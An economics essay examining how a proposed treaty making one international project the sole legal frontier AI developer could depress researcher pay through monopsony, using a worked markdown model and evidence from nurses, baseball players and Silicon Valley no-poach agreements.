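# One legal employer for frontier AI research: pay, exit and the pull of unsanctioned projects

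## The proposed single project and today's market for frontier researchers

Frontier AI development is the training or improvement of the most capable general AI systems. In late 2026 a small number of companies do nearly all of it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. They compete for customers and for the same few thousand researchers. Some people in AI policy think this competition is dangerous because it rewards whoever builds fastest, and they have proposed a treaty to end it. Under the treaty, a single international project would do the frontier work, and the member states would forbid anyone else to do it.

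The proposed single project does not exist, and its advocates have argued for it mainly as a safety measure. Banning all other frontier work would also leave researchers, who can now compare offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, with one lawful employer in their speciality. Economists call this monopsony. In the strict sense, a monopsonist is the only buyer of labour, but the term also covers any employer that can lower pay without losing all its workers. How much this would matter depends partly on how exclusive the project would be in practice, and on what researchers now earn and how easily they move between employers.

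### What the proposals would ban

The proposals define their legal limits by compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. Compute is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A limit of 10^24 FLOP caps the total arithmetic that may go into training one system.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban every other training run above 10^24 FLOP and would require cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' runs, to block them. Controls on the supply of advanced chips would follow. Narrow systems,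 such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would be unaffected.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) kept the same limit and split the range below it into two zones. Below a lower "danger threshold", companies could do as they liked. Between that threshold and 10^24 FLOP, they could train a system only after giving a regulator positive evidence that it was safe. Both zones count as permitted AI work, meaning AI research and products below the legal limit, which anyone may still pursue, subject to the safety requirement in the upper zone.

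In 2023 Miotti described 10^24 FLOP as about the size of ChatGPT, but that is now a low limit. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took roughly four and five times that much computing. The Consortium's designers also expected to lower the limit over time, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. If the ban were adopted today at its original figure, it would reach well below the leading models and cover work that many second-rank companies do. A ban that covers more work leaves researchers fewer legal jobs that use the same skills.

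The Consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues describe would have a single, highly secure site, cut off from the internet, where scientists would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Staff would sign secrecy agreements, with prison as the penalty for breach, and a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from similar work for a time. The project would choose people for their expertise but would also consider conflicts of interest, security and the spread of nationalities, so a strong record at a present-day laboratory would not guarantee a place. It would attract them with "exclusive resource access, cutting-edge research, reputation, and funding", a list that does not include salary.

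Two further features of the design could affect the labour market, though the paper does not discuss them in those terms. The Consortium would begin by matching existing systems with safer ones, and would stop building if it could not prove them safe. Compared with today's companies, it might therefore want far fewer people who are good at making models more capable. The paper also allows for a variant with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Some competition for staff would survive inside the monopoly if those laboratories could bid against one another, but not if they shared one pay scale.

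The philosopher William MacAskill set out a newer, looser proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He called it "Intelsat for AGI" after the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries important to chip production, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Other countries, including China, could join later. Under the outline, members would "agree to ban all frontier training runs outside of the project".

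The draft treaty that accompanies the outline is less strict than that sentence. It sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the Consortium's figure, and lets a member exceed it with the project's approval, subject to oversight that verifies the new model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Training below the limit stays unrestricted, so the range of permitted AI work would be far wider than under the Consortium. If approvals came easily, private companies might go on hiring for very large training runs of their own, so the project would be the sole employer for such work only to the extent that it refused permission.

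Intelsat for AGI may not create a single employer even then, because it would do little research in-house. It would contract the work to one or more companies (MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Researchers would presumably still work for the same kind of employer as they do now. With a single contractor, their position would be much like that of the Consortium's staff. With two or three, they could still threaten to leave for a rival, although every offer would draw on the same public budget. The choice of contractor would need a two-thirds vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so governments would in effect be voting on how many employers the frontier labour market has.

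On recruitment, MacAskill expects an international project to appeal to Americans who would hesitate to work for their own government, and to foreigners uneasy about helping the United States to dominate. He also lists a ban on citizens working for AI projects based in the United States among the threats other countries could use to get the United States to negotiate. A government could then use its researchers as leverage and, without consulting them, take away their option to work for those projects.

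### Arrangements that resemble a sole legal project

For questions about pay, a sole legal project means one international project that is allowed to do frontier AI development while its member states ban all other such work. Both conditions are necessary, and public debate often conflates schemes that meet only one.

A halt would ban frontier AI research without creating a single project to carry it out legally. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research on better training methods, which would let people reach dangerous abilities without crossing the compute limit, and on more efficient AI chips, which would use less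 electricity for the same performance and so make a secret data centre easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal, and companies could go on serving the models they already have, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. But no one could legally hire researchers for frontier work, so there would be no employer to hold down their pay for it, and Scher and colleagues accept that some experts could become unemployed. They mention an internationally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

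Suppose the United States created a national project by taking over frontier development within its borders and banning private efforts there. An American researcher would then have one legal frontier employer at home, but companies or governments in other countries could lawfully hire for the same work. The project's control over pay would depend on whether its staff were willing and able to emigrate. An international project would have the same weakness if a major state stayed out, because researchers could join an unsanctioned project. An unsanctioned project is frontier AI development outside the sole legal project, either hidden inside a member state or open in a state that has not joined.

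Another proposal is a publicly funded laboratory that competes with companies, often called "CERN for AI". The label is confusing because Miotti also uses it for the Consortium. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has no legal monopoly, but physicists who want to use the Large Hadron Collider must go there because nobody else has built such a machine. A public AI laboratory without a ban on others would lack even that advantage, because several companies already own enormous computing clusters. It would be one more employer bidding for researchers, and if it affected pay at all, it would probably raise it.

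### How many researchers there are

The usual estimate of the number of frontier researchers comes from Scher and colleagues, who started by counting the contributors credited on six models. OpenAI named 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. Three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, had between 168 and 199 each. The total is 2,708. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI publish too little to be included in the count. After allowing for them and for other companies, Scher and colleagues estimated about 5,000 technical staff.

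The estimate of 5,000 researchers across the industry is rough, and by now probably low. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, at an average of $106,920 per employee per month, which implies about 5,300 employees. Many of them work in sales, recruiting or accounting, but a workforce that size at one company makes 5,000 researchers across the industry seem low. In June 2026 Scher put the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands, without a new count. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ close to a million.

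Scher and colleagues say that the people among the 5,000 whose absence would stall a frontier model likely number in the hundreds. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That is one executive's opinion about whom to put in charge of a budget, and people he has never heard of may be just as able. The distinction still matters for a sole employer, because it could set terms for thousands of engineers who can replace one another but would be in a weaker position with 150 people it could not do without, if there really are that many.

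Automation could change both numbers before any treaty took effect. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by then, perhaps all of it. A project that could run most of its experiments with AI agents would need fewer human researchers and have less reason to compete for them, whatever the law allowed.

### What they earn

Two sets of company accounts give the firmest pay figures. The first are Anthropic's, which became public when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must lodge before selling shares on the stock market. Kabir reports an average of about $1.28 million a year per employee, taken from an update to that prospectus. This figure is what staff cost the company, not what they take home, and it covers everyone on the payroll.

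The second set of figures comes from OpenAI's British subsidiary. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 employees. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), follows the Guardian in attributing £87 million of this to wages and £168 million to equity (shares in the company or rights to them). The average cost per employee had been £1.1 million a year earlier. This figure also mixes occupations, because the London office has sales, marketing and government-affairs staff as well as researchers, who are at the top of the range. Neither company's average isolates the pay of a typical frontier researcher, but together they show that ordinary employment at two leading companies costs well over a million dollars a head.

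Equity made up about two-thirds of the London package, and without it the average was roughly £790,000. The paper value of equity in a private company depends on what the last investors paid, and employees can turn it into cash only through a stock-market listing or a special sale. Much of researchers' current pay is therefore a bet on future profits. A treaty that moved frontier research into a public project would reduce the value of existing shares and end new grants, since a Consortium of states would presumably have no shares to give. Intelsat for AGI would have less of this problem, because its contractors could keep granting their own stock, and MacAskill's plan even lets individuals buy equity in the project itself.

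Pay outside the two companies is less well documented. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) puts the top of the Israeli market at 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, though this figure comes from press reporting and is unaudited. It is still a useful check on the Californian numbers, because a global project would hire from many countries and many good researchers earn less than the average employee in San Francisco.

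The amounts that made headlines are mostly offers, and the details are disputed. In July 2025, reports circulated that Meta was offering researchers signing payments of up to $100 million. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) writes in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making offers, and that an Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, confirmed they were real. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing payment and said the number combined several kinds of compensation. Kabir mentions a Meta package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, whose recipient left after a year. In China, recruiters talk of new doctoral graduates receiving as much as eight or nine million yuan a year (well over $1 million), but no company has confirmed this. These stories are evidence that a few people can command extraordinary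 sums, but they are poor evidence of how large the sums were and don't show what the median researcher earns.

宁明亮Seerning also argues that companies set a star's pay by how much they would lose if a rival hired that person. On this account, part of the pay is an insurance premium, which lasts only as long as the race and the buyers' cash. The rest reflects the value of the marginal product, meaning the money value of what one more researcher adds to the employer's output. That can be large without any race: recruiters argue that a frontier model costs upwards of $100 million to train and that one person with a better training method can save tens of millions. A sole legal project would have no rival to insure against, but it would still need its training runs to work. If the account is right, the first part of today's pay would vanish and the second could in principle survive. Nobody has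 measured how big each part is, so it is unclear how far pay could fall before anyone could fairly call it exploitation.

### How often they move

Researchers change employers often, and the most senior do so publicly. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists several departures from 2026. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly to return to OpenAI. Several of Meta's expensive recruits left soon after arriving.

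Anecdotes about celebrities could mislead, but broader figures are available. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a People in AI count cited by 宁明亮Seerning. If Scher and colleagues' figure of 5,000 frontier staff worldwide were right, and all those who left Meta were frontier staff, they would make up nearly a sixth of the total. More probably, many people with the title "research scientist" don't work on frontier models. Either way, Meta ended up with slightly fewer research scientists, despite some of the most lavish recruiting in the industry.

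The same source gives a median tenure of 0.8 years for researchers at Anthropic, which probably reflects rapid hiring rather than high turnover. Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150 percent. When a group grows that much in a year, most of its members arrived during that year, so the median would be below twelve months even if nobody had left. The figure does confirm that many researchers were willing to leave what they had been doing.

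Money explains only some of this. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock-market listing, and that some think they have limited time to sell their skills before AI systems take over more of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that people are joining for the pay rather than the mission. But researchers also say they move for access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A single legal project would affect these motives differently. Researchers who care most about computing power could lawfully use more than the limit only at the project, and might accept a sizeable pay cut to work there. Those who disagreed with the project's technical approach would have no other legal frontier employer to join.

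## How a sole employer can hold down pay

The economist Joan Robinson first used the word monopsony in print in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Textbooks still illustrate it with a mining town that has one mine. Modern economists usually care less about the number of employers than about how workers respond when pay changes. Alan Manning opened a 2003 book on monopsony by asking what would happen if an employer cut pay by one cent. Under perfect competition, every worker would leave at once, because other employers would still offer the old rate for the same work. Real employers are rarely in that position. *Monopsony in labor markets* (Manning, 2021) reviews accumulating evidence that they have considerable monopsony power.

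The usual measure of an employer's power over pay is the labour supply elasticity, the percentage by which its workforce changes when its pay changes by one percent. If the elasticity is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its staff. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) treat a value below about 10 as meaningful monopsony power. They also point out that even a very large employer may have little power if workers regard other jobs as close substitutes. So even if a treaty made one project the only lawful frontier employer, that project might not be able to cut pay by much.

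Some arrangements hold down pay without a sole employer. In a no-poaching pact, separate employers promise not to recruit one another's staff, who can still go to any firm outside the pact. A pay cap, set by law or by an association of employers, applies however many employers there are. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, for example, strictly limits what American colleges may give their athletes. Boal and Ransom's *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* cites a 1993 estimate that a top college football player's output was worth about $500,000, many times what the player received.

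A market with a few large employers lies between monopsony and competition. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) sets out the simplest model, in which each employer decides how many people to hire while taking its rivals' hiring as given. The gap between a worker's value to the employer and their pay, as a fraction of pay, equals the employer's share of jobs in the market divided by the market's labour supply elasticity. If MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI split its work between two contractors of equal size, the gap would be half what a single contractor could impose at the same elasticity.

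That result depends on how the contractors compete. If they bid on pay for identical jobs, two are enough to push pay up to the full value of the work, because either could take the other's whole staff by offering slightly more. Azar and Marinescu say economists generally consider this version unrealistic for labour markets, and real jobs are rarely identical.

### The markdown rule

If an employer pays everyone in a given job the same rate, w, and the number of people willing to work for it, L, rises with w, it must raise w slightly to hire one more person. The extra cost is the newcomer's salary plus the raise for everyone already there, or w + L × (dw/dL), where dw/dL is the rise in pay needed to attract one more person.

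The labour supply elasticity is e = (dL/dw) × (w/L), so L × (dw/dL) equals w/e, and one more person costs w × (1 + 1/e). An employer that wants the largest possible surplus goes on hiring until this cost reaches V, the value of the marginal product. At that point V = w × (1 + 1/e), which rearranges to:

w / V = e / (1 + e)

According to *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020), workers receive 90 percent of what they are worth to the employer when the elasticity of labor supply to that employer is 9. They receive half when it is 1.

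The markdown is the gap between V and w. Some economists report it as a fraction of pay, 1/e, and others as a fraction of value, 1/(1 + e). At an elasticity of 2, the same gap is 50 percent of pay or 33 percent of value, so how to read a published figure depends on which fraction it uses. Azar and Marinescu use the fraction of pay and report that most estimates for ordinary employers fall between 15 and 50 percent.

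The rule applies to an employer that posts one rate, wants the largest surplus and has no other reason to care what it pays. Sokolova and Sorensen mention minimum wages, union contracts and workers' sense of fairness as reasons a firm may not use all its power. A public project might not seek a surplus at all. If it had a fixed salary budget and orders to hire as many researchers as possible, it would spend the whole budget, and pay would depend mainly on the budget's size.

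There is also some evidence against the model itself. Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026), in *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, tested it on the high minimum wage that Germany introduced in 2015. Measured markdowns responded only 0 to 25 percent as much as the model predicted. They leave open whether the measurements were wrong, markdowns mostly reflect something other than monopsony, the minimum wage caused widespread labour shortages, or the model is incomplete. The failure may not carry over to AI researchers, because a minimum wage affects people at the bottom of the pay scale, but it would still be unwise to use the formula to calculate a precise salary.

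### A worked example

A small invented market shows what happens when the employer chooses both pay and the number of staff. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. Researchers differ in their reservation pay, the lowest pay at which each would take the job. The least demanding would come for about 0.5, and to attract L researchers at a common rate an employer must pay:

w = 0.5 + L/2000

The value of the marginal product falls as the staff grows, because an employer puts people on the most useful work first:

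V = 3.5 − L/1000

Competing employers bid pay up until it equals V. Solving 0.5 + L/2000 = 3.5 − L/1000 gives 2,000 researchers, each earning 1.5.

A sole employer must consider how each extra researcher changes the whole salary bill. That bill is L × w, or 0.5L + L²/2000, and it rises by 0.5 + L/1000 with each person hired. Setting that increase equal to V gives 1,500 researchers paid 1.25 each, the last of whom is worth 2.0. The markdown rule gives the same answer. The elasticity at that point is 5/3, so pay should be 62.5 percent of 2.0, which is 1.25.

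The employer stops at 1,500 researchers because it would gain nothing by hiring another. The next researcher is worth $2.0 million and would come for slightly more than $1.25 million, but to attract that person the employer must raise everyone's pay by $500. The raise costs $750,000 across 1,500 people, which brings the total cost of the hire to $2.0 million.

The markdown in this example is 0.75, but pay is only 0.25 lower than under competition. The other 0.5 comes from a rise in V from 1.5 to 2.0, because a smaller staff leaves valuable work undone. Pay is therefore 37.5 percent below V but only about 17 percent below its competitive level. People who use markdowns to forecast how far pay would drop will usually overestimate the drop.

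### Pay set person by person

The sole employer stops at 1,500 because hiring another researcher would mean raising everyone's pay. If it could instead find out each person's reservation pay and offer exactly that, each new researcher would cost only their own salary. The employer would then keep hiring until reservation pay equals V, at 2,000 people. The first would earn about 0.5 and the last 1.5, with an average of 1.0.

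| Amounts in $ million a year | Competing employers | Sole employer, one rate | Sole employer, individual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers hired | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average pay | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Value of the last researcher hired | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Total salary bill | 3,000 | 1,875 | 2,000 |
| Employer's surplus | 2,000 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Researchers' gain over reservation pay | 1,000 | 562.5 | 0 |

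An employer that can set each researcher's pay individually does as much research as competing employers would, but keeps the entire gain by paying each person just enough to make them willing to work there. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025) makes the related point that markdowns do not necessarily signal inefficiency. A sole legal project could therefore fill every post and still pay many of its staff far less than they are worth, so unfilled posts would be a poor test of underpayment.

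Frontier laboratories already negotiate pay individually with their most sought-after researchers. The packages that Meta reportedly offered in 2025 were set for particular people rather than by pay grade. Caldwell and colleagues explain that bargaining can settle pay anywhere between a worker's value and their outside option, which is the best alternative they would have if they refused or left the job. In the German evidence that Caldwell and colleagues cite, most firms were willing to pay two people differently even if they thought them equally productive, but many workers did not negotiate even when they had another offer.

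No employer knows exactly the lowest pay a researcher would accept, and researchers have reason to exaggerate it. A sole legal project might still know more about it than Anthropic or Google does now. It would know which alternatives the law had closed, and the background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" that Hausenloy and colleagues want for their Consortium could reveal who had debts or could not easily move abroad.

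Resentment among staff would limit how far the project could vary pay for similar work. Caldwell and colleagues summarise work by Dube, Giuliano and Leonard at a large American retailer, where the pay of close co-workers strongly affected whether people quit and the market rate had only a weak effect. Two researchers on the same team who earned $600,000 and $1.4 million for similar work would probably not stay content once they found out, and a publicly funded body may be unable to keep salaries secret. Adopting an administrative pay scale would bring the project closer to the single-rate case.

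### Pay that reflects rivalry between laboratories

A treaty could lower pay even if the project did not use its monopsony power, because it would remove the part of a star's pay that has been described as insurance against a rival.

Suppose each laboratory in the invented market would pay an extra 0.6 to keep any given researcher away from its competitors. The laboratories would then bid as if V were 4.1 − L/1000, hire 2,400 people between them and pay each one 1.7. If a single project replaced them and paid researchers their full value, pay would fall to 1.5. If the project also used its monopsony power, pay would fall to 1.25. The end of defensive bidding would account for 0.20 of the total drop of 0.45, and monopsony for the other 0.25.

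These two losses call for different responses. A researcher whose pay falls from 1.7 to 1.5 is worse off but still earns as much as the last person hired adds to the research. Requiring the project to pay that full value would prevent the further fall to 1.25 but would not restore the 1.7. The defensive bids in this example also drew an extra 400 people into frontier laboratories. The last of them added only 1.1 and would not have come for less than 1.7. If the lowest pay such people would accept reflects what they could contribute elsewhere, the world gains when they leave.

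Public statements about real salaries are mixed. Ben Mann of Anthropic called Meta's offers quite cheap compared with the value the companies create. If that is right, ordinary productivity could justify most of the pay. 宁明亮Seerning also reports that an Anthropic co-founder publicly refused to match Meta's pay. This counts against the theory that laboratories bid up to what they would lose if a researcher left, unless Anthropic expected its researchers to stay for other reasons.

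Speed makes the division harder still. If a researcher saves a company three months, the company may launch before its rivals and take their customers. A project without competitors would gain only from having the system three months earlier, and one that put safety first might place little value on that. So part of the apparent value of a researcher's marginal product today may exist only because companies are racing.

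After a treaty, the project's own hiring would in principle help to distinguish monopsony from the end of defensive bidding as the cause of lower pay. Under monopsony, at least if the project paid a single rate, it would have posts in which another researcher was worth much more than the salary on offer. There would be few such posts if pay had fallen because defensive bidding had ended.

### Whether a legal monopoly means a low elasticity

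So far the example has assumed that researchers respond only weakly to pay. A legal monopoly doesn't guarantee this, but Caldwell and colleagues show that, with the same workers, a sole employer faces a lower elasticity than it would with competitors. When one of several competing employers raises pay, it draws some people from its rivals and others from outside the market. A sole employer can draw people only from outside.

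A sole employer would not necessarily push pay far down. According to Azar and Marinescu, studies typically put the elasticity of labor supply at 2 to 6 for a single firm and 0.5 to 5 for a whole market. By the markdown rule, a sole employer would pay a third of the value a worker produces at an elasticity of 0.5 and five-sixths at 5. Where the project would fall in that range depends on what else frontier researchers could do, not on the legal monopoly alone. Researchers who leave might move to permitted AI work, a university or a hedge fund, or join an unsanctioned project.

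Suppose these alternatives were good enough that nobody would join the project for less than 1.25, making the supply curve w = 1.25 + L/8000. Competing employers would still hire 2,000 people at 1.5. A sole employer would now hire 1,800 at 1.475, and the elasticity would be about 6.6. Pay would fall by less than 2 percent, compared with 17 percent in the original example, although the employer's legal monopoly would be just as complete. Even an employer that knew everyone's reservation pay and paid each person exactly that could lower the average only to about 1.375.

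The compute limit would therefore affect pay as well as safety, because the project would have to offer more to compete with permitted AI work if the limit were higher.

Researchers' tastes also affect the elasticity. Caldwell and colleagues think employers' power in general probably comes mainly from differences in what people like about their jobs. The more frontier researchers differ in how much they value the largest computing clusters, the further the project could cut pay while losing only the people who cared least about working there.

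The only employer in a town may still have little power to hold down pay, as the coal towns of Appalachia show. In the early 1920s, 79 percent of West Virginia's coal miners lived in housing that belonged to their employer, often in a town with no other work. Boal and Ransom nevertheless report that a 1 percent pay cut drove away at least 2 percent of a mine's workforce within the year, and most of it eventually. They estimate that the mines could push pay down by only about 5 percent, because miners could go to another mine. Frontier AI researchers would not have that option within the member states, because a treaty would leave only one legal employer for their work.

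Elasticity also grows with time. Caldwell and colleagues cite Bassier and Manning, who show that an employer's short-run elasticity equals its quit rate multiplied by its long-run elasticity. In their setting, the short-run elasticity was between 1 and 2 and the long-run elasticity between 4 and 6. 宁明亮Seerning cites a People in AI estimate that Meta was losing about 19 percent of its research scientists a year in 2026. If their long-run elasticity were 5, which is only a guess, their short-run elasticity would be about 1. An employer in that position could cut pay, see little effect for some months and conclude that the cut was safe, then keep losing people for years.

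### Estimates from ordinary employers

Economists have estimated the labour supply elasticity many times, though rarely for workers like frontier AI researchers. Sokolova and Sorensen collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies. Most came from directly measuring how staffing, quits or recruitment responded to pay. The median of these direct estimates was about 1.4, which implies that workers receive 58 percent of the value they produce. A smaller group of studies instead measured how pay varied with the number of staff. Their median implied an elasticity of around 14, with pay only 7 percent below the value workers produce.

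Such a large difference between methods makes any single average hard to trust. Sokolova and Sorensen also found signs that researchers doing direct studies tend to discard negative estimates. Discarding them raises the average published elasticity, which makes employers look less powerful than they may be.

Caldwell and colleagues updated the collection to 73 studies. The median elasticity was 1.9 and the mean 3.0, and the middle half of the studies fell between 1.2 and 3.7. The average was about 4 in studies that followed a firm's response to a surge in demand for its products, and about 2 in studies of an outside change in pay, such as a new law. They suggest that the methods disagree partly because a firm with a surge in orders may recruit harder and improve working conditions while it raises pay. The extra hires would then make workers seem more responsive to money than they are.

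All these employers had competitors, and many employed nurses, teachers or shop staff. The reviews are good evidence that an employer can underpay people without a legal monopoly, but weak evidence of how large the markdown would be for a few thousand AI researchers, who change jobs often, hear about rival offers quickly and can move between countries. Elasticity in today's frontier market may be well above 1.9. If so, a treaty would have to lower it substantially before researchers were as easy to underpay as ordinary workers already are.

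*Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, 2010), the best-known study of a pay change imposed from outside, examined hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Until 1991 these hospitals paid nurses on a national scale with only small local adjustments. In San Francisco they offered new nurses $14.00 an hour in 1990, when other hospitals in the area averaged $16.30. In Milwaukee they paid slightly more than their neighbours. A new law then tied pay at each veterans' hospital to the local market rate and gave the hospital money to fill its vacancies. Pay rose sharply at some hospitals and hardly at all at others, for reasons that had little to do with how many nurses wanted to work there.

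Staiger and colleagues compared 155 veterans' hospitals and 1,179 others in 1990 and 1992. When a hospital's pay rose by 10 percent relative to its two nearest competitors, its nursing staff grew by 0 to 2 percent, an elasticity of about 0.1. Nearby hospitals also raised pay in response, which they would have had no reason to do in a perfectly competitive market. A 10 percent rise at a veterans' hospital led others within 15 miles to raise pay by about 2 percent, and those 15 to 30 miles away by about 1 percent.

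Taken literally, an elasticity of 0.1 would mean that a nurse was worth about ten times their pay. Staiger and colleagues do not believe this, because nurses have longer than two years to move. They calculate that a nurse would be worth about 50 percent more than their pay if supply were perfectly elastic in the long run and hospitals discounted the future at 5 percent a year.

Their data covered only starting pay, which may have risen faster than other nurses' pay, and the veterans' hospitals may have offset the raises by offering less flexible schedules. Either would make the measured elasticity too low. An earlier study by Daniel Sullivan found an elasticity of 1.26 after one year and 3.85 after three. Boal and Ransom (2002) estimated that nurses were underpaid by close to zero. After decades of studying nurses, economists still disagree about how much power hospitals have over their pay.

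Nurses were slow to move even though the typical veterans' hospital in the sample had about ten other hospitals within 15 miles. The study supports the idea that a sole legal project could lose few staff soon after a pay cut. It cannot show how many researchers would eventually leave, or what happens when nobody else can legally hire them for the same work.

### Baseball players and software engineers

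Baseball players are a closer match for star researchers, because they are few, famous and highly specialised. Until 1976 a reserve clause in their contracts bound each player to one team, so the teams did not bid against one another. In 1974 the economist Gerald Scully estimated that the average player earned only about 20 percent of what his performance was worth, according to the American Economic Association's note *The Impact of Injuries on Player Valuation* (2016). Other estimates that Boal and Ransom cite range from one-seventh to just under half.

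After 1976, baseball players with at least six years' experience could negotiate with any team, a right called free agency, and salaries soared. The economist Andrew Zimbalist estimated that by 1989 the gap between players' value to their teams and their pay was close to zero. Competition had also raised pay in the sport's early history. Rival leagues appeared in 1882, 1901 and 1913, and salaries rose quickly each time. When the dominant league bought out or absorbed its rival, salaries fell again, usually by about half.

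This is strong evidence that highly paid specialists can lose a lot when employers stop bidding for them. The loss may be smaller in AI, because most players had no other job that paid nearly as well as baseball. A frontier researcher who could earn $800,000 in permitted AI work would be in a much stronger position. Under the markdown rule, pay at 20 percent of value would correspond to an elasticity of only 0.25. But teams negotiated with players individually, so the low pay may reflect bargaining more than how many players would have quit.

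Baseball also mixes monopsony with rivalry. Every win for one team is a loss for another, so a team that signs a star gains partly by weakening its opponents. High salaries under free agency may include some of the defensive bidding that 宁明亮Seerning sees in AI, and part of the fall in pay when a rival league disappeared may have come from the end of that bidding. A reserve clause is also harsher than a treaty that only creates one employer. Scully describes it as part of a set of agreements among owners, including drafts that gave one team the exclusive right to bargain with each new player.

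The evidence from the occupations closest to AI research comes from Silicon Valley. From at least 2005 to 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar each had at least one secret agreement with another company not to recruit or hire the other company's employees. Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, describes how managers told recruiters which people were off limits and how a complaint from one chief executive to another could end a recruiter's career. A whistleblower prompted the US Department of Justice to investigate in 2009, and the agreements collapsed.

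Gibson used salary reports that employees posted on Glassdoor between 2007 and 2018 to compare the eight firms with other technology companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the pacts ended. Salaries at the colluding firms were about 5 percent lower while the pacts lasted and had caught up by 2012. The average firm had about two pacts, so each pact lowered salaries by roughly 2.5 percent. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson 2024), a later version of the study, estimates the total effect at 5.6 percent.

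The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* reports that the agreements cost affected workers around $28,000 each over five years, and at least $3.1 billion in all. The companies paid $435 million in damages.

The Glassdoor data begin two years after the pacts did, so Gibson could observe how pay changed when the pacts ended but not when they began. If Apple and Google would have raised salaries faster than Cisco after 2009 anyway, the estimate would wrongly include that difference as an effect of the pacts. Pay caught up gradually over about two years, which is at least consistent with competition returning.

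For a sole legal project, 5 percent is more likely to be too low than too high. The employees of the eight firms could still move to Amazon, Microsoft or a start-up and do much the same work, and most of them probably did not know about the pacts. But they earned an average of $93,158 in 2009 dollars, far less than frontier researchers do now, and few of them can have had several companies competing to hire them individually. Simply scaling up the effect of losing some bidders would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of losing all of them.

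Gibson's figures for stock bonuses may be more relevant to AI. They rest on much less complete data but suggest that bonuses were about 40 percent lower during the pacts. An employer can usually cut next year's stock grant more easily than an agreed salary. Frontier researchers take much of their pay in equity, so they would probably be more exposed to such cuts than the engineers of 2009 were.

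## Outside options and bargaining

The engineers Gibson studied could respond to a low offer from Google by applying to Amazon. If only one frontier AI project were legal, researchers would have no legal rival to apply to. Their pay would depend heavily on their outside option, including its salary, the work itself and any legal risk.

### What counts as an outside option

*Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) defines the outside option as the job a worker would expect to get if the current one disappeared. A researcher at the sole legal project might be able to choose among a university post, a job in permitted AI work and early retirement. Only the best of these affects the researcher's bargaining position.

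Reservation pay, the least a person would accept, depends on their outside option and what they think of the project. Suppose two researchers have the same outside option, a university job paying $300,000. One dislikes background checks and wouldn't join the project for less than $500,000. The other badly wants to use the project's computing clusters and would join for as little as $200,000.

The two amounts can differ even for people who care only about money. A jobseeker might get offers one at a time, with $400,000, $800,000 and $1.2 million equally likely, and calculate that it is best to wait for an offer above $600,000. This person's reservation pay is $600,000, but the job they eventually accept will pay $1 million on average.

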